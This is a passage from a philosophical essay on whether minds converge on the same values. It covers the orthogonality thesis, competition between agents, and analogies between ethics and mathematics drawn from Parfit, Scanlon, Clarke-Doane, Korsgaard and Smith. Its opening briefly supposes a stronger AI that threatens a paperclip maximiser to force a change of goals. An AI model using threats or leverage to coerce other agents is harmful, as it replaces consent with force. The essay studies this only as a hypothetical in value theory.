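There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser agrees because this will result in more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller and colleagues (2020) treat such cases as counterexamples to the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence in *every* environment.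 They accept that almost any such pair is compatible in *some* environment. These cases give little support to convergence, since a powerful staple maximiser could use the same threat and offer to make the paperclip maximiser switch to staples.

So reflection can lead minds to the same values only if their ultimate goals are at least partly unsettled. In answer to Lindenfors, Häggström explains how to classify a mind that changes its goal, but not how common such minds are. Humans seem to be among them. One commenter on Armstrong's draft even doubted that humans have goals in the strict sense, as opposed to habits and vague values expressed in words. Perhaps evolution almost always produces creatures like this, and they can acquire real goals only through philosophy.

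### Would a clever enough mind see that paperclips are pointless?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but not for general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. They imagine an AI whose goal is to win at Go. Theorists readily suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, so Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad.

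Häggström replies that the machine could consider this thought without accepting it. Intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad, provided it doesn't affect the number of wins. If "bad" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as causing suffering, the machine may well agree that killing everyone is bad, but agreeing might not change what it wants.

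A moral realist might answer that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom allows for this, but says that a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to fully understand them. This is a good argument that dangerous machines are possible, but a weaker one against the convergence thesis, which can exclude minds that lack the faculty as long as enough others have it.

Another argument, from a comment on Armstrong's draft, is that a mind may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, because it has to work out, for example, how to make decisions. The same ability might lead it to question its goals. Philosophers tend to dislike arbitrariness, and the ultimate philosopher might conclude that every goal except pleasure and the avoidance of pain is arbitrary. Another commenter replied that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve any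 goal, but that an agent with a definite goal gains nothing by exchanging it for a less arbitrary one. As stated, this reply covers only agents whose goals are already definite. Armstrong said that nobody knows enough about how philosophy works either to rule the suggestion out or to call it likely.

### Values that shift with intelligence

Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, the claim that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. Even ideal rationality has free parameters, including the agent's utility function and its initial probabilities for claims it can't test. Her alternative, the Obliqueness Thesis, is that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thinking and values that stay fixed.

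One of her arguments is that a simple mind can't have fully consistent preferences about a complicated world, because that would take too much computation. So its values have to change as it becomes more capable. Another is that we express values in terms of concepts, and learning changes our concepts. Someone who values free will may not know what to value after studying physics.

Taylor also points out that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose you think the chance of rain is 25%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to you if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. The expected value of carrying it is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Someone else thinks the chance of rain is 40% but cares half as much about what happens if it rains, so for them the expected value is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. That is your figure divided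 by 1.25. The expected value of any other option would be divided by the same number, so the two of you always make the same choices. If behaviour doesn't determine which beliefs and values someone has, it is harder to insist that reflection changes only beliefs. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments.

Taylor models how a mind with limited computing power should think as logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. The algorithm may give almost any probability to statements that can't be proved or disproved, but it keeps adjusting those probabilities to fit its other beliefs. Taylor thinks values may behave similarly, so that reflection constrains them without completely settling them.

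Two minds might both change their values a lot and end up further apart. Taylor's "very intuitive" guess is that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, which would be close to full convergence, though she says it is unclear what question she is answering. Wei Dai replied that unless all mature superintelligences must end up with the same values, it matters as much as ever which values they have.

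Even if the orthogonality thesis is false, that would not necessarily favour human values. In the comments on Arbital's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high. But he also said that if some goals are unsuitable for very capable minds, "human values" are more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

### Does competition favour some goals?

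*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026) accepts that strange minds are possible and that no argument persuades every mind, but claims that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to win. A paperclip maximiser has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes, and to resist modifications that would make it stronger but weaken its goal. A rival that only wants to become more capable has to do neither. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier post with a similar argument, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

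Several readers replied that this doesn't address orthogonality, which is about which minds someone who deeply understood intelligence could design. Nobody, they said, thinks that competition favours all goals equally. One doubted that new concepts change values so easily, since physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that losing one's belief in God certainly can change one's goals. A third pointed out that ants do very well without being clever, so competition might favour swarms of simple agents that copy themselves quickly. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe.

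The strongest objection, which lumpenspace raises in the essay, is that an agent with a silly goal might win early, eliminate its rivals and end the competition. lumpenspace answers that the winner would still have to deal with new threats and internal decay, as Rome and the British Empire did. The comparison is doubtful because an artificial agent might be able to give its successors exact copies of its goals, which no emperor could do.

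Even if lumpenspace is right, values would converge because minds with other goals were eliminated, rather than through reflection. The surviving minds would agree on wanting more intelligence, which humans might not care about. This would fit Cotton-Barratt's thesis only if humans, on reflection, came to want roughly the same thing.

### Minds that can change their ends

If we set pure goal-maximisers aside, the remaining claim is that a sizeable share of minds with unsettled ends would reach approximately the same values. This would be trivial if "unsettled" meant "able to move towards our values", but a mind can revise its ends by many different standards. One species might give up any end it comes to see as arbitrary, while another gives up any end its ancestors would have been ashamed of. Both could reflect sincerely and still reach very different values. A commenter on Armstrong's draft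 similarly argued that agents that care about the properties of their own goals would probably settle into a self-consistent set of goals, but that there are likely to be many such sets.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that moral arguments can move humans, perhaps because we share a framework of preferences about what to prefer. The restricted thesis requires that many non-human minds share enough of this framework to reach values close to ours, and that could easily be false.

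The restriction also makes it harder to estimate what share of minds would agree. If most minds evolve, and evolution rarely produces settled goals, then the restriction still covers most minds. But evolved creatures may build machines with fixed goals, and the machines could come to outnumber them. Evolved creatures might also settle their own goals too early. Two very similar species could then end up with different values because one stopped reflecting sooner.

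The restricted thesis is therefore true only if minds with separate histories have similar standards for revising their ultimate goals and apply those standards for long enough. Mathematicians seem to do something like this with their standards of proof, perhaps because there are mathematical truths to find.

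## Are values discovered in the way mathematical truths are?

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus in the seventeenth century. János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia independently worked out the same non-Euclidean geometry in the nineteenth. Many people expect aliens to know about prime numbers, because any species that can count and multiply can find out that 7 has no factors except itself and 1.

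The mathematician Yuri Manin (2009), in *Truth as value and duty*, describes an especially strict kind of agreement. He invents a news report about a Cambridge student who wins an award for measuring pi with unprecedented precision. The report is absurd because nobody needs to measure pi. Mathematicians can calculate it in many ways and prove that every correct method gives the same digits, to any length. If two calculations differ at the billionth digit, at least one contains a mistake.

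If values were discovered in the way mathematical truths are, a species' original moral instincts would no more affect the values it finally reached than the first formula it learned for pi would affect the digits it calculated. Lasting disagreement would be a sign of error. The philosopher G. E. Moore took roughly this view. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Justin Clarke-Doane, 2024) quotes his remark that a man who starts by making 5 + 7 = 25 will naturally get 34 when he adds 9. Moore thought that people who disagree about ethics have made similar mistakes, and that they are harder to persuade of this only because ethics is more complicated.

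### Pinker, Parfit and Scanlon on moral truth

The psychologist Steven Pinker compares the moral sense to the number sense. People are born with a rough idea of number, but once they reason about it carefully, they can't choose the results. Anyone who understands two, four and addition has to conclude that 2 + 2 = 4. In a 2008 essay for The New York Times, Pinker suggests that moral reasoning might force conclusions on us in the same way. A passage from his book *The Blank Slate*, reproduced in the blog post *inherent logic of morality* (2003), predicts that moral systems would evolve towards similar conclusions even on different planets.

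Pinker defends only "a few If-Thens", not a list of commandments contained in the universe, and he bases them on two features of the world. One is that two people can often both gain by cooperating. Suppose two neighbours each have more food than they can eat before it rots. If both share, each gains 3. If both hoard, each gains 1. If only one shares, the hoarder gains 4 and the sharer nothing. Each would like to be the only hoarder, but if both hoard, each gets 1 instead of 3. Pinker argues that two people who talked this over rationally would aim for the outcome in which both share, and that this doesn't depend on how human brains are wired.

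The other feature is that perspectives are interchangeable. A man who asks a driver not to run him over can't expect her to listen if he also claims the right to run her over. Anyone can say "My interests are special because they are mine" with equal justification. Pinker finds this idea in Kant, Rawls and the Golden Rule. Another of his essays, *Why It Is Rational To Be Good* in Persuasion, lists Judaism, Christianity, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and Islam among the traditions that discovered versions of the rule independently.

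Some of those religions grew out of others, so there were fewer independent discoveries than religions on the list, and humans made all of them. A bigger problem is that the argument from cooperation assumes each party wants to be better off. It recommends sharing as a means to that end, so two neighbouring species could accept it without having any ultimate values in common. Pinker himself exempts a "Galactic Overlord", who has no need to persuade anybody. Impartiality goes further, but it doesn't determine what to be impartial about. A species that cared only about honour could treat everyone's honour impartially and still not care about pain.

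Derek Parfit made the bolder claim that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants. His *Normativity* (2006) discusses a young Swiss guest of the philosopher R. M. Hare who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare told him that to call something important is to express concern about it. Since the guest was concerned about several things, he couldn't seriously say that nothing mattered. Parfit thought Hare had overlooked a sense of "matters" in which suffering matters whether or not anyone is concerned about it.

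Parfit explained how such a claim could be true by comparing ethics with mathematics. People can know that there are infinitely many primes without first deciding whether numbers exist in a realm outside space and time. The blog post *Non Metaphysical Cognitivism* (2010) quotes him as holding that some claims about reasons are "in the strongest sense true" even though reasons needn't exist as part of nature or any other realm. In his view, we recognise these truths by thinking carefully, much as we recognise that an argument is valid.

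T. M. Scanlon reached a similar position by treating science, mathematics and talk about reasons as separate domains, each with its own standards. On this view, people can make true claims about reasons without first detecting them scientifically. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, quotes Scanlon as holding that talk in a domain can be true as long as it is well defined, coherent and consistent with other domains, such as science.

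Parfit also came to expect agreement. In 1984 he wrote that secular ethics was at a very early stage and that nobody could yet predict whether everyone would come to agree, as in mathematics. In his later Convergence Claim, he predicted that nearly everyone would have sufficiently similar beliefs about what matters and what we ought to do if they all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same moral concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

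*Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement”* (2013), a reader's outline, lists Parfit's explanations of why people disagree now. They may have different factual beliefs, have something to gain, or not want to lose face. They may apply the same principle to different circumstances, as monogamists and polygamists might. Sometimes the question has no precise answer. Parfit thought that once we allow for all this, we find a good deal of agreement, for example that suffering is bad for whoever suffers.

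Defining "distorting influence" risks the circularity that also threatens ideal observer theories, because the term can't simply mean whatever leads people to the wrong conclusions. Parfit counts stubborn commitment to one's own beliefs as a distortion, and a religious believer might reasonably object to that. Also, "suffering" may simply mean having very bad experiences, in which case everyone agrees that it is bad only because of what the word means. That agreement would leave open how much suffering matters compared with knowledge, honour or anything else.

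Parfit predicted convergence and also tried to demonstrate it. He argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and rule consequentialism, which judges moral rules by their results, agree about which acts are wrong. He wrote that their supporters are "climbing the mountain on different sides". In his review, *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, Mark Schroeder points out that Parfit chooses the best version of Kant's theory using assumptions about reasons that Kantians may well reject. So Parfit has shown that the theories agree if those assumptions hold. That could be an important result, but it doesn't show that Kantians and consequentialists never deeply disagreed.

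### Why do mathematicians agree?

Mathematicians might agree because they can check each other's reasoning step by step, because they start from the same axioms, or because they discover their mistakes when they apply their results to the world.

Checking proofs is the easiest of these to reproduce in ethics. In a formal proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Published proofs are much less detailed. In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, Clarke-Doane describes a proof as an argument that convinces experts that a formal proof exists. Moral philosophers can also give arguments that others can check. They can argue, for example, that causing suffering for fun is wrong, that bear-baiting causes suffering for fun, and that bear-baiting is therefore wrong. An alien who didn't care about bears could still confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises.

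But the alien could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. The philosopher James Rachels thought ethics fell short of mathematics here, because mathematics has proofs and ethics does not. Clarke-Doane's *Moral Epistemology* (2014) replies that mathematical proofs have the same limitation, since they show only that a theorem is true if the axioms are.

So the comparison depends on whether mathematical axioms are any more secure than moral ones. Bertrand Russell noticed in 1907 that axioms, though often called self-evident, are frequently more doubtful than the theorems they imply. Clarke-Doane's example is the Axiom of Replacement in set theory, which is roughly that if you replace each member of a set according to a definite rule, the result is also a set. Few people would find this obvious in full generality. Mathematicians accept it largely because it lets them prove things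 they already found plausible. This is very close to Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium.

Mathematicians also disagree about basic principles more than outsiders realise. Hermann Weyl rejected the least upper bound principle, although the standard theory of calculus depends on it. According to this principle, if a collection of one or more real numbers never goes above some limit, there is a smallest limit that it never goes above. Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. The logician Harvey Friedman reports seeing some people question whether 2<sup>100</sup> exists.

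Far fewer people dispute mathematical axioms than argue about abortion, but Clarke-Doane argues that the right comparison is the proportion of people with an opinion who disagree. Most mathematicians work out what follows from the axioms and have no serious view about which axioms are true. Disagreement is common among those who do. It is also harder to explain away than moral disagreement, because people's incomes and religions don't depend on axioms such as the least upper bound principle.

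Everyone accepts that 1 + 1 = 2, except a few philosophers who reject all of mathematics. Clarke-Doane replies that everyone except those who reject all of morality accepts that burning babies for fun is wrong, and that it is sometimes permissible for some people to stand up. Agreement on claims this safe settles little else in either subject. Nelson, for example, could accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and still reject most of arithmetic.

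This is a good answer to someone who trusts mathematics but dismisses ethics because people disagree about it. It gives less support to the convergence thesis, because a civilisation deciding what to do with a galaxy can't put off choosing its axioms as mathematicians can. Mathematicians can work together for a lifetime without settling which axioms are true, since they can agree about what each set implies.

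Mathematics seems to have its clearest advantage over ethics in its usefulness. Gilbert Harman argued that physicists rely on mathematics to explain what they observe but never need to mention right and wrong. On this view, our observations indirectly support mathematics but not basic moral principles. Clarke-Doane points out that this support covers only part of mathematics. Physics probably doesn't need the Axiom of Replacement, and Hartry Field has tried to show that it could do without numbers.

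However, even partial support helps explain why separate civilisations would share a lot of mathematics. Mistakes in arithmetic spoil almost any project, but a project with unusual ends can still succeed. Societies with bad rules about theft or promises may do worse, but this corrects only their means, not their ends.

### The parallel postulate

Clarke-Doane's main example of a question about axioms comes from Euclid. If two straight lines cross a third, and the two inner angles on one side add up to less than 180°, must the two lines eventually meet on that side? According to the parallel postulate, they must.

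Suppose the two lines cross the third one metre apart, at angles of 90° and 89°. In Euclidean geometry they meet about 57 metres away. In a sufficiently curved hyperbolic space, as described by Bolyai and Lobachevsky, they never meet. If either geometry contains a contradiction, so does the other. Whether the parallel postulate is true of physical space has an answer, which depends on what that space is like. In pure mathematics there is no single answer, because the postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones. Asking further which are the *real* lines can reveal only how people use the word "line".

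The discovery of non-Euclidean geometry is an awkward example of convergence, because Bolyai and Lobachevsky agreed about what follows if the parallel postulate is false. Euclid could have agreed with them without giving up any of his beliefs about lines. If moral agreement is of this kind, it consists of conditionals. A hedonist and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both accept that *if* only pleasure matters, a life of unvarying bliss is the best life. Every civilisation might accept this conditional and thousands of others like it without sharing any terminal values.

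Clarke-Doane thinks most of mathematics is like geometry in this respect, a view he calls pluralism. According to pluralism about sets, for example, there are many kinds of equally real set-like things, and only some of them obey the Axiom of Choice. Pluralism is a form of realism, because these things exist whatever anyone thinks. But a dispute about whether the axiom is true is no deeper than a dispute about Euclid's lines.

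Clarke-Doane's main argument for pluralism is that it helps answer a challenge from Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field. Numbers and sets don't cause anything, so it is hard to see how our beliefs about them could be reliable. Field argued that we should lose confidence in these beliefs if explaining their reliability seems impossible even in principle. Clarke-Doane takes the challenge to be about whether we could easily have had false beliefs. If there were only one universe of sets, we could have, since mathematicians might easily have settled on different axioms without ever meeting a contradiction. If there are many universes, those axioms would still have been true, but of a different universe.

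Arithmetic is an exception to pluralism. A computer could be programmed to search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop if it found one. Clarke-Doane thinks there has to be a fact about whether it would ever stop. Without such facts, he argues, there would be no fact about whether any theory is consistent, including our theories of physics. So the example of the aliens' prime numbers still holds under pluralism, and mathematics includes more than facts about what follows from given axioms. Someone who wants convergence in ethics would need to find a moral counterpart of arithmetic, with substantial results as well as safe claims like the one about standing up.

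The reliability challenge may be less serious for ethics than for mathematics, leaving aside whether evolution makes it more serious. In *Moral Epistemology*, Clarke-Doane observes that moral claims are about people and events, which affect us, whereas "2 is prime" is about a number, which does not. Even if wrongness itself causes nothing, the same may be true of being a restaurant, over and above the cooking, serving and paying that go on there, and nobody is puzzled that people can recognise restaurants. He tentatively concludes that there may be no challenge to moral realism as strong as Benacerraf's and Field's challenge to mathematical realism.

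### Ought and ought*

Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) asks what would happen if pluralism were true of ethics as well. His *Objectivity and Evaluation* works through the case of killing one person to save five. Suppose our word "ought" refers to a property that depends on consequences, so that we ought to kill the one. A rival property, which he calls ought*, depends on rules against killing, and we ought* not to kill the one. Another community might build its moral life around ought* as we build ours around ought, and neither community would have any false beliefs.

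In geometry, we can say that the parallel postulate is true of some kinds of lines and false of others, and nobody has to choose between them. But someone who could save five people by killing one has to choose whether to do it. Knowing what they ought to do, and what they ought* to do under an alternative concept of ought, still leaves open which to do. Clarke-Doane argues that even all the facts together, including moral facts, don't settle what to do. If someone proposes a further fact about what we have most reason to do, we can define an alternative concept, reason*, and ask the same question again.

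Scanlon's position seems especially vulnerable to this argument. Talk about ought and talk about ought* can each be well defined, coherent and compatible with science, so both meet his conditions for truth. Those conditions allow many moral truths, but they don't single out one set for every civilisation to discover.

A realist could answer that one of the two properties is special because it marks a real division in the world, as "electron" does and "electron or teapot" does not. Matti Eklund objects that being fundamental in the physicist's sense has no bearing on which of two communities has better taste or morals. If "special" means that we ought to be guided by the property, the users of ought* can say that they ought* to be guided by theirs.

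Sarah McGrath offers two other replies. The first is that facts clearly can settle some questions, since the facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane answers in *Replies* that a person still has to draw that inference, and that someone with an unusual logic might decline to. McGrath's second reply is that "ought" may have no alternatives. Some philosophers say the same of consciousness, because it is hard to make sense of a creature that is conscious in some alternative sense (conscious*) but not conscious. If she is right, any alien that makes moral judgements is judging what we call "ought", which would remove one way for civilisations to diverge. But Clarke-Doane thinks the practical question of what to do would remain. Someone deciding whether to help a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that help is possible. They don't need to check that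 helping has the property of being good, and if by some impossibility it lacked that property, they should help anyway.

Sharon Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, doubts that the question of what to do stays open once someone has settled what they ought to do. She suggests that nobody who fully understands "ought" can sincerely accept that they ought to do something without intending to do it, except through weakness of will. On this view, someone who hesitates after learning about ought* is reconsidering what they ought to do rather than facing a further question.

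Berry proposes that accepting a claim about what one ought to do requires a practical commitment. She may well be right about how we use the word "ought", but her proposal gives little support to the idea that different minds would reach the same values. Aliens with a different commitment would be using a different concept, and they could go on using it without making any mistake.

Clarke-Doane calls practical questions objective, meaning that a person can give only one answer to each, because a person can do only one thing at a time. Objectivity in this sense doesn't imply that two people will give the same answer. One civilisation can kill one person to save five while another lets the five die, and each will have answered its own question about what to do.

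### What would explain moral agreement?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that when scientists converge on an answer, we can hope to explain their agreement by the fact that the answer represents how things are. Two laboratories measure the charge of the electron and get the same number because electrons have that charge. Williams thought people might converge in ethics too, but that even then it would be a mistake to suppose they had been guided by how things are. We can explain why two societies both forbid theft by what people need in order to live together, without adding that theft is wrong.

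Roger Crisp draws a similar comparison between morality and mathematics in a passage quoted in Clarke-Doane's *Précis*. He says that some mathematical practices develop because of the way things are, whereas morality serves human well-being, and different moral practices would probably have emerged if human nature had involved different motivations.

Parfit and Scanlon can reply that Williams's test is too strict. The number 7 doesn't cause anyone to believe that it is prime, so if agreement had to be caused by the facts it concerns, mathematics would fail along with ethics. This is a fair point, but it needn't vindicate ethics. Mathematical facts seem to help explain things even though they cause nothing, and scientists usually can't find a remotely attractive explanation without them. Moral explanations are easier to replace. For example, some realists have cited the badness of slavery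 to explain why opposition to it grew. Clarke-Doane finds such cases much less impressive than the mathematical ones, because they have an obvious non-moral explanation. One could cite the suffering of enslaved people, their resistance and what others learned about both.

Williams's contrast is mainly about truth, and the convergence thesis could hold without moral truth. But the reason people agree also affects how widely we should expect the agreement to extend. If people agree that 7 is prime because it follows from what they mean by 7, any mind that can multiply should agree too. But if people forbid theft because they own things and live close together, we should expect the same rule only from aliens who also live that way.

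### Knowing a theorem and not caring

Mathematicians converge on beliefs, while the convergence thesis is about what minds value. A civilisation could prove that there are infinitely many primes and take no interest in the fact. This wouldn't show that the proof was flawed or that the civilisation had misunderstood it.

Parfit's Convergence Claim predicts similar beliefs about what matters, so it too leaves a gap between belief and motivation. An alien species might accept, for good reasons, that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, yet be no more moved to act by this than by a theorem about primes. Many moral realists accept that this could happen, since they think a person can know what is right and feel no desire to do it.

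Wanting to do something is also different from deciding to do it. Clarke-Doane notes that a weak-willed person may be motivated to do something they have decided against. For example, a man who has resolved to stop drinking can still want another glass. This fits Bostrom's point that a strong desire could override even a belief that motivates by itself.

A realist can insist, as Berry's suggestion about "ought" would allow, that nobody truly accepts a moral claim without being committed to acting on it. On this view, the aliens who recorded that suffering is bad and carried on as before did not really believe it. But this weakens the comparison with mathematics. Any mind that can follow a proof can come to believe the theorem, whatever its desires. If believing that suffering is bad requires caring about suffering, a mind that doesn't care might follow every step of the argument and still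 not believe the conclusion.

The analogy with mathematics works best for moral beliefs that a mind can hold without being motivated by them, but such beliefs would not by themselves give different species the same terminal values. Understanding could do that only if there were something no mind could understand without coming to care about it. Pain is a more promising candidate than any theorem, because a creature in agony wants it to stop without needing an argument.

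## Could reason or experience tell any mind what to value?

One way to get a mind to care about the conclusion of a moral argument, and not just follow the reasoning, is to start from something that already motivates that mind. Some followers of Kant start from the ability to act for reasons, and argue that anyone who uses it is already committed to certain values, whether or not they have noticed. Hedonists start from pleasure and pain, whose value seems evident to whoever feels them. If either group is right, very different minds could come to share some ultimate values without first agreeing on a moral premise.

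### Korsgaard on valuing reason

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything must value the ability to reason, in other people as well as in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) illustrates her view with Camille, who is an artist, a French citizen and the lover of a man called Auguste.

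1. Camille can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. A cat that wants to chase a bird simply chases it, but Camille needs a reason.
2. Her reasons come from the ways she thinks of herself. As an artist she has a reason to teach her pupils well, and as Auguste's lover she has a reason to be faithful to him.
3. She can step back from these roles too. She could give up painting, or Auguste, and a role gives her reasons only while she endorses it.
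4. She can't give up having any roles at all, because then she would have no reason to do anything. She needs them because she is a being that acts for reasons, a capacity that Korsgaard calls "humanity".
5. Whatever Camille values, then, she treats her own humanity as able to make things worth pursuing. So she must value her humanity.
6. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too.

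Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all". By this argument, a mafioso who kills out of loyalty to his family fails as a rational agent, because he can't justify his actions by principles that everyone could adopt. An alien that could question its own desires would also have "humanity" in this sense.

Several critics reject step 5, because a thing can make value possible without being valuable itself. A play can't be boring without an audience, but that doesn't make the audience boring. Korsgaard replies that some standards need no further support because they are part of what a thing is. Just as a building that can't shelter anyone is not a house, a creature that doesn't even try to follow the principles of practical reason is not an agent.

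The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent in this demanding sense. Korsgaard's defenders answer that only an agent can ask for a reason to be one, so anyone who asks is already an agent. Enoch replies that being unable to escape an activity doesn't give you a reason to do it well. Whether a mind counts as an agent hardly matters for the convergence thesis. If aliens launched fleets and settled planets without following Korsgaard's principles, the effect on those planets would be the same even if philosophers decided that the aliens were not really acting.

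Step 6 looks weaker still. Camille needs her own ability to reason to act, but not anyone else's. Two chess players can each accept that the other has an equally good reason to try to win, without wanting the other to succeed. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so someone who understands your plea for help has already begun to treat your reasons as reasons for them too. This seems true of most human conversation. But another species might treat a plea simply as information about what the speaker wants, as a chess player treats an opponent's threat.

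Even if the argument works, it settles little. Most Kantians deny that rationality alone yields a complete set of duties. Onora O'Neill defends a more modest version. She argues that a group of agents can't coherently adopt principles that would destroy the agency of some of its members, which rules out coercion and deceit. Beings who respected one another's reason in this way could still have almost any kind of art, family life or ambition.

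### Smith on what fully rational agents would want

Michael Smith made convergence part of the definition of a reason. *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) explains that Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* tries to reconcile two common beliefs about morality, that moral claims are objective and that they move people to act. These beliefs seem to conflict because, on Hume's account, only desires move people, and desires differ. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) restates his original two-part solution.

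By Smith's definition, you have a reason to do something if you would want it done after correcting everything open to criticism in your beliefs and desires. You would know all the relevant facts, imagine the alternatives vividly, and make your desires as general, coherent and unified as possible. But people could do all this and still want different things because they started with different desires. Smith thought real reasons couldn't depend on such an accident, so he added that something is truly desirable only if *every* fully rational being would want it. Agreement among all existing people would not be enough. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, that would still be an accident, because other beings could have wanted something else.

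In the second part, Smith argued that rational beings would in fact agree. Moral argument tends to lead people to agree, and Smith thought the best explanation was that they were gradually discovering truths that reason alone can establish. Rational people's desires would follow their beliefs about what is desirable, so if they shared those beliefs, they would desire the same things.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejects both parts, and begins by distinguishing two ways desires can converge. You and I might want the same outcome, as when we both want you to have the larger slice of cake. Or each of us might want the same thing for himself, as when we both want the larger slice and quarrel over it. Smith had the second kind in mind, so for him rational beings who each wanted only their own pleasure would have converged, even though they might fight one another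 forever. The convergence thesis requires the first kind, because its defenders expect minds to want roughly the same world.

Convergence is also easy to find if we describe the shared desire vaguely enough. Two people may both want to listen to music, while only one of them wants to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Perhaps all rational beings want to live a good life, but we could infer almost nothing from that about what they would do.

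Smith accounts for differences in taste with conditional desires. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar, and that he would have the same reason if he came to prefer wine. Everyone could therefore share the desire "if I prefer wine, let me have wine". Sobel accepts that this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he doesn't want to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy cruelty. For full convergence, rational beings would have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and share all their ideals.

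Some of those ideals are personal. Some people want to go on dressing fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, and they needn't think scruffy people are immoral or irrational. Smith's claim implies that if everyone became fully rational, either everyone would have such ideals or no one would.

Sobel also finds it incredible that reasons depend on universal agreement. If some possible rational being never came to agree, then on Smith's definition nobody would have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. Sobel likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and he thinks that is enough reason to choose chocolate.

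This dispute about the word "reason" affects how much the argument can prove. On Smith's definition, someone certain that there are reasons could infer that all rational beings would converge. But someone who doubts that they would converge could just as well infer that there are no reasons, and Smith notes that some readers of his book drew that conclusion. On Sobel's view, neither inference works.

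David Lewis was more cautious. He proposed that, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He saw the attraction of a theory on which everyone would value the same things, but the draft essay *Should we expect moral convergence?* notes that he left open whether they would. It seems right to define value first and then ask whether everyone would agree. We can use a definition to work out what would follow from agreement, but not how a lobster-like species would respond to imagining a human life.

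Sobel points out that, in the history of moral argument, people have often come to agree for reasons other than good reasoning. Many of the arguments that won were bad, and some won because the people who would have objected couldn't. Others succeeded only among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. Smith needs examples of radically different cultures that came to agree because of facts and logic, and even those would be evidence only about humans.

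### Smith's second attempt

Smith now calls his original defence of convergence a failure. To explain why, he imagines two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both reason very well, and each studies the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. To save convergence, Smith would have to say that at least one of them is not an ideal reasoner. He can't use false moral premises to identify the worse reasoner, because he wanted to use ideal reasoners' agreement to show that moral truths exist. In 1994 he blamed such cases on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define either without assuming which conclusions were right.

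Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, without approving of parasites. He thinks we can similarly rank agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. The best agents would succeed even if their circumstances had been somewhat different.

Followers of Hume believe that an agent's reasons depend only on a coherent version of whatever he happens to want. If they are right, he could easily fail to get what he wants. A young man who wants to become a monk might give away money he will need at forty, when he wants to raise a family. Other people with different aims might also stop him. An agent would be safer from both dangers if all agents, including his later self, wanted to help one another and not interfere.

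Smith therefore includes two desires in his account of the ideal agent. One is that every agent should have the abilities needed to learn about the world and satisfy desires in it. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities, unless they are using them to interfere with someone else. Every possible ideal agent would share these desires. Beyond that, each may live as he likes, and Smith no longer objects if an agent's other ends are arbitrary.

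The argument is weakest where it moves from what I need to what I should want. To succeed, I need you to be willing to leave me alone, but my willingness to leave you alone matters only indirectly, if at all. Smith closes this gap by supposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. A sufficiently powerful tyrant might also get whatever he wanted. Smith could answer that the tyrant's success is fragile, since he would fail if he were weaker, but the tyrant might accept this and not care. Even if fragility makes him a worse agent, it doesn't follow that he has a reason to become a better one, just as it doesn't follow that a tapeworm that took nothing from its host, and so was a poor parasite, would have a reason to improve.

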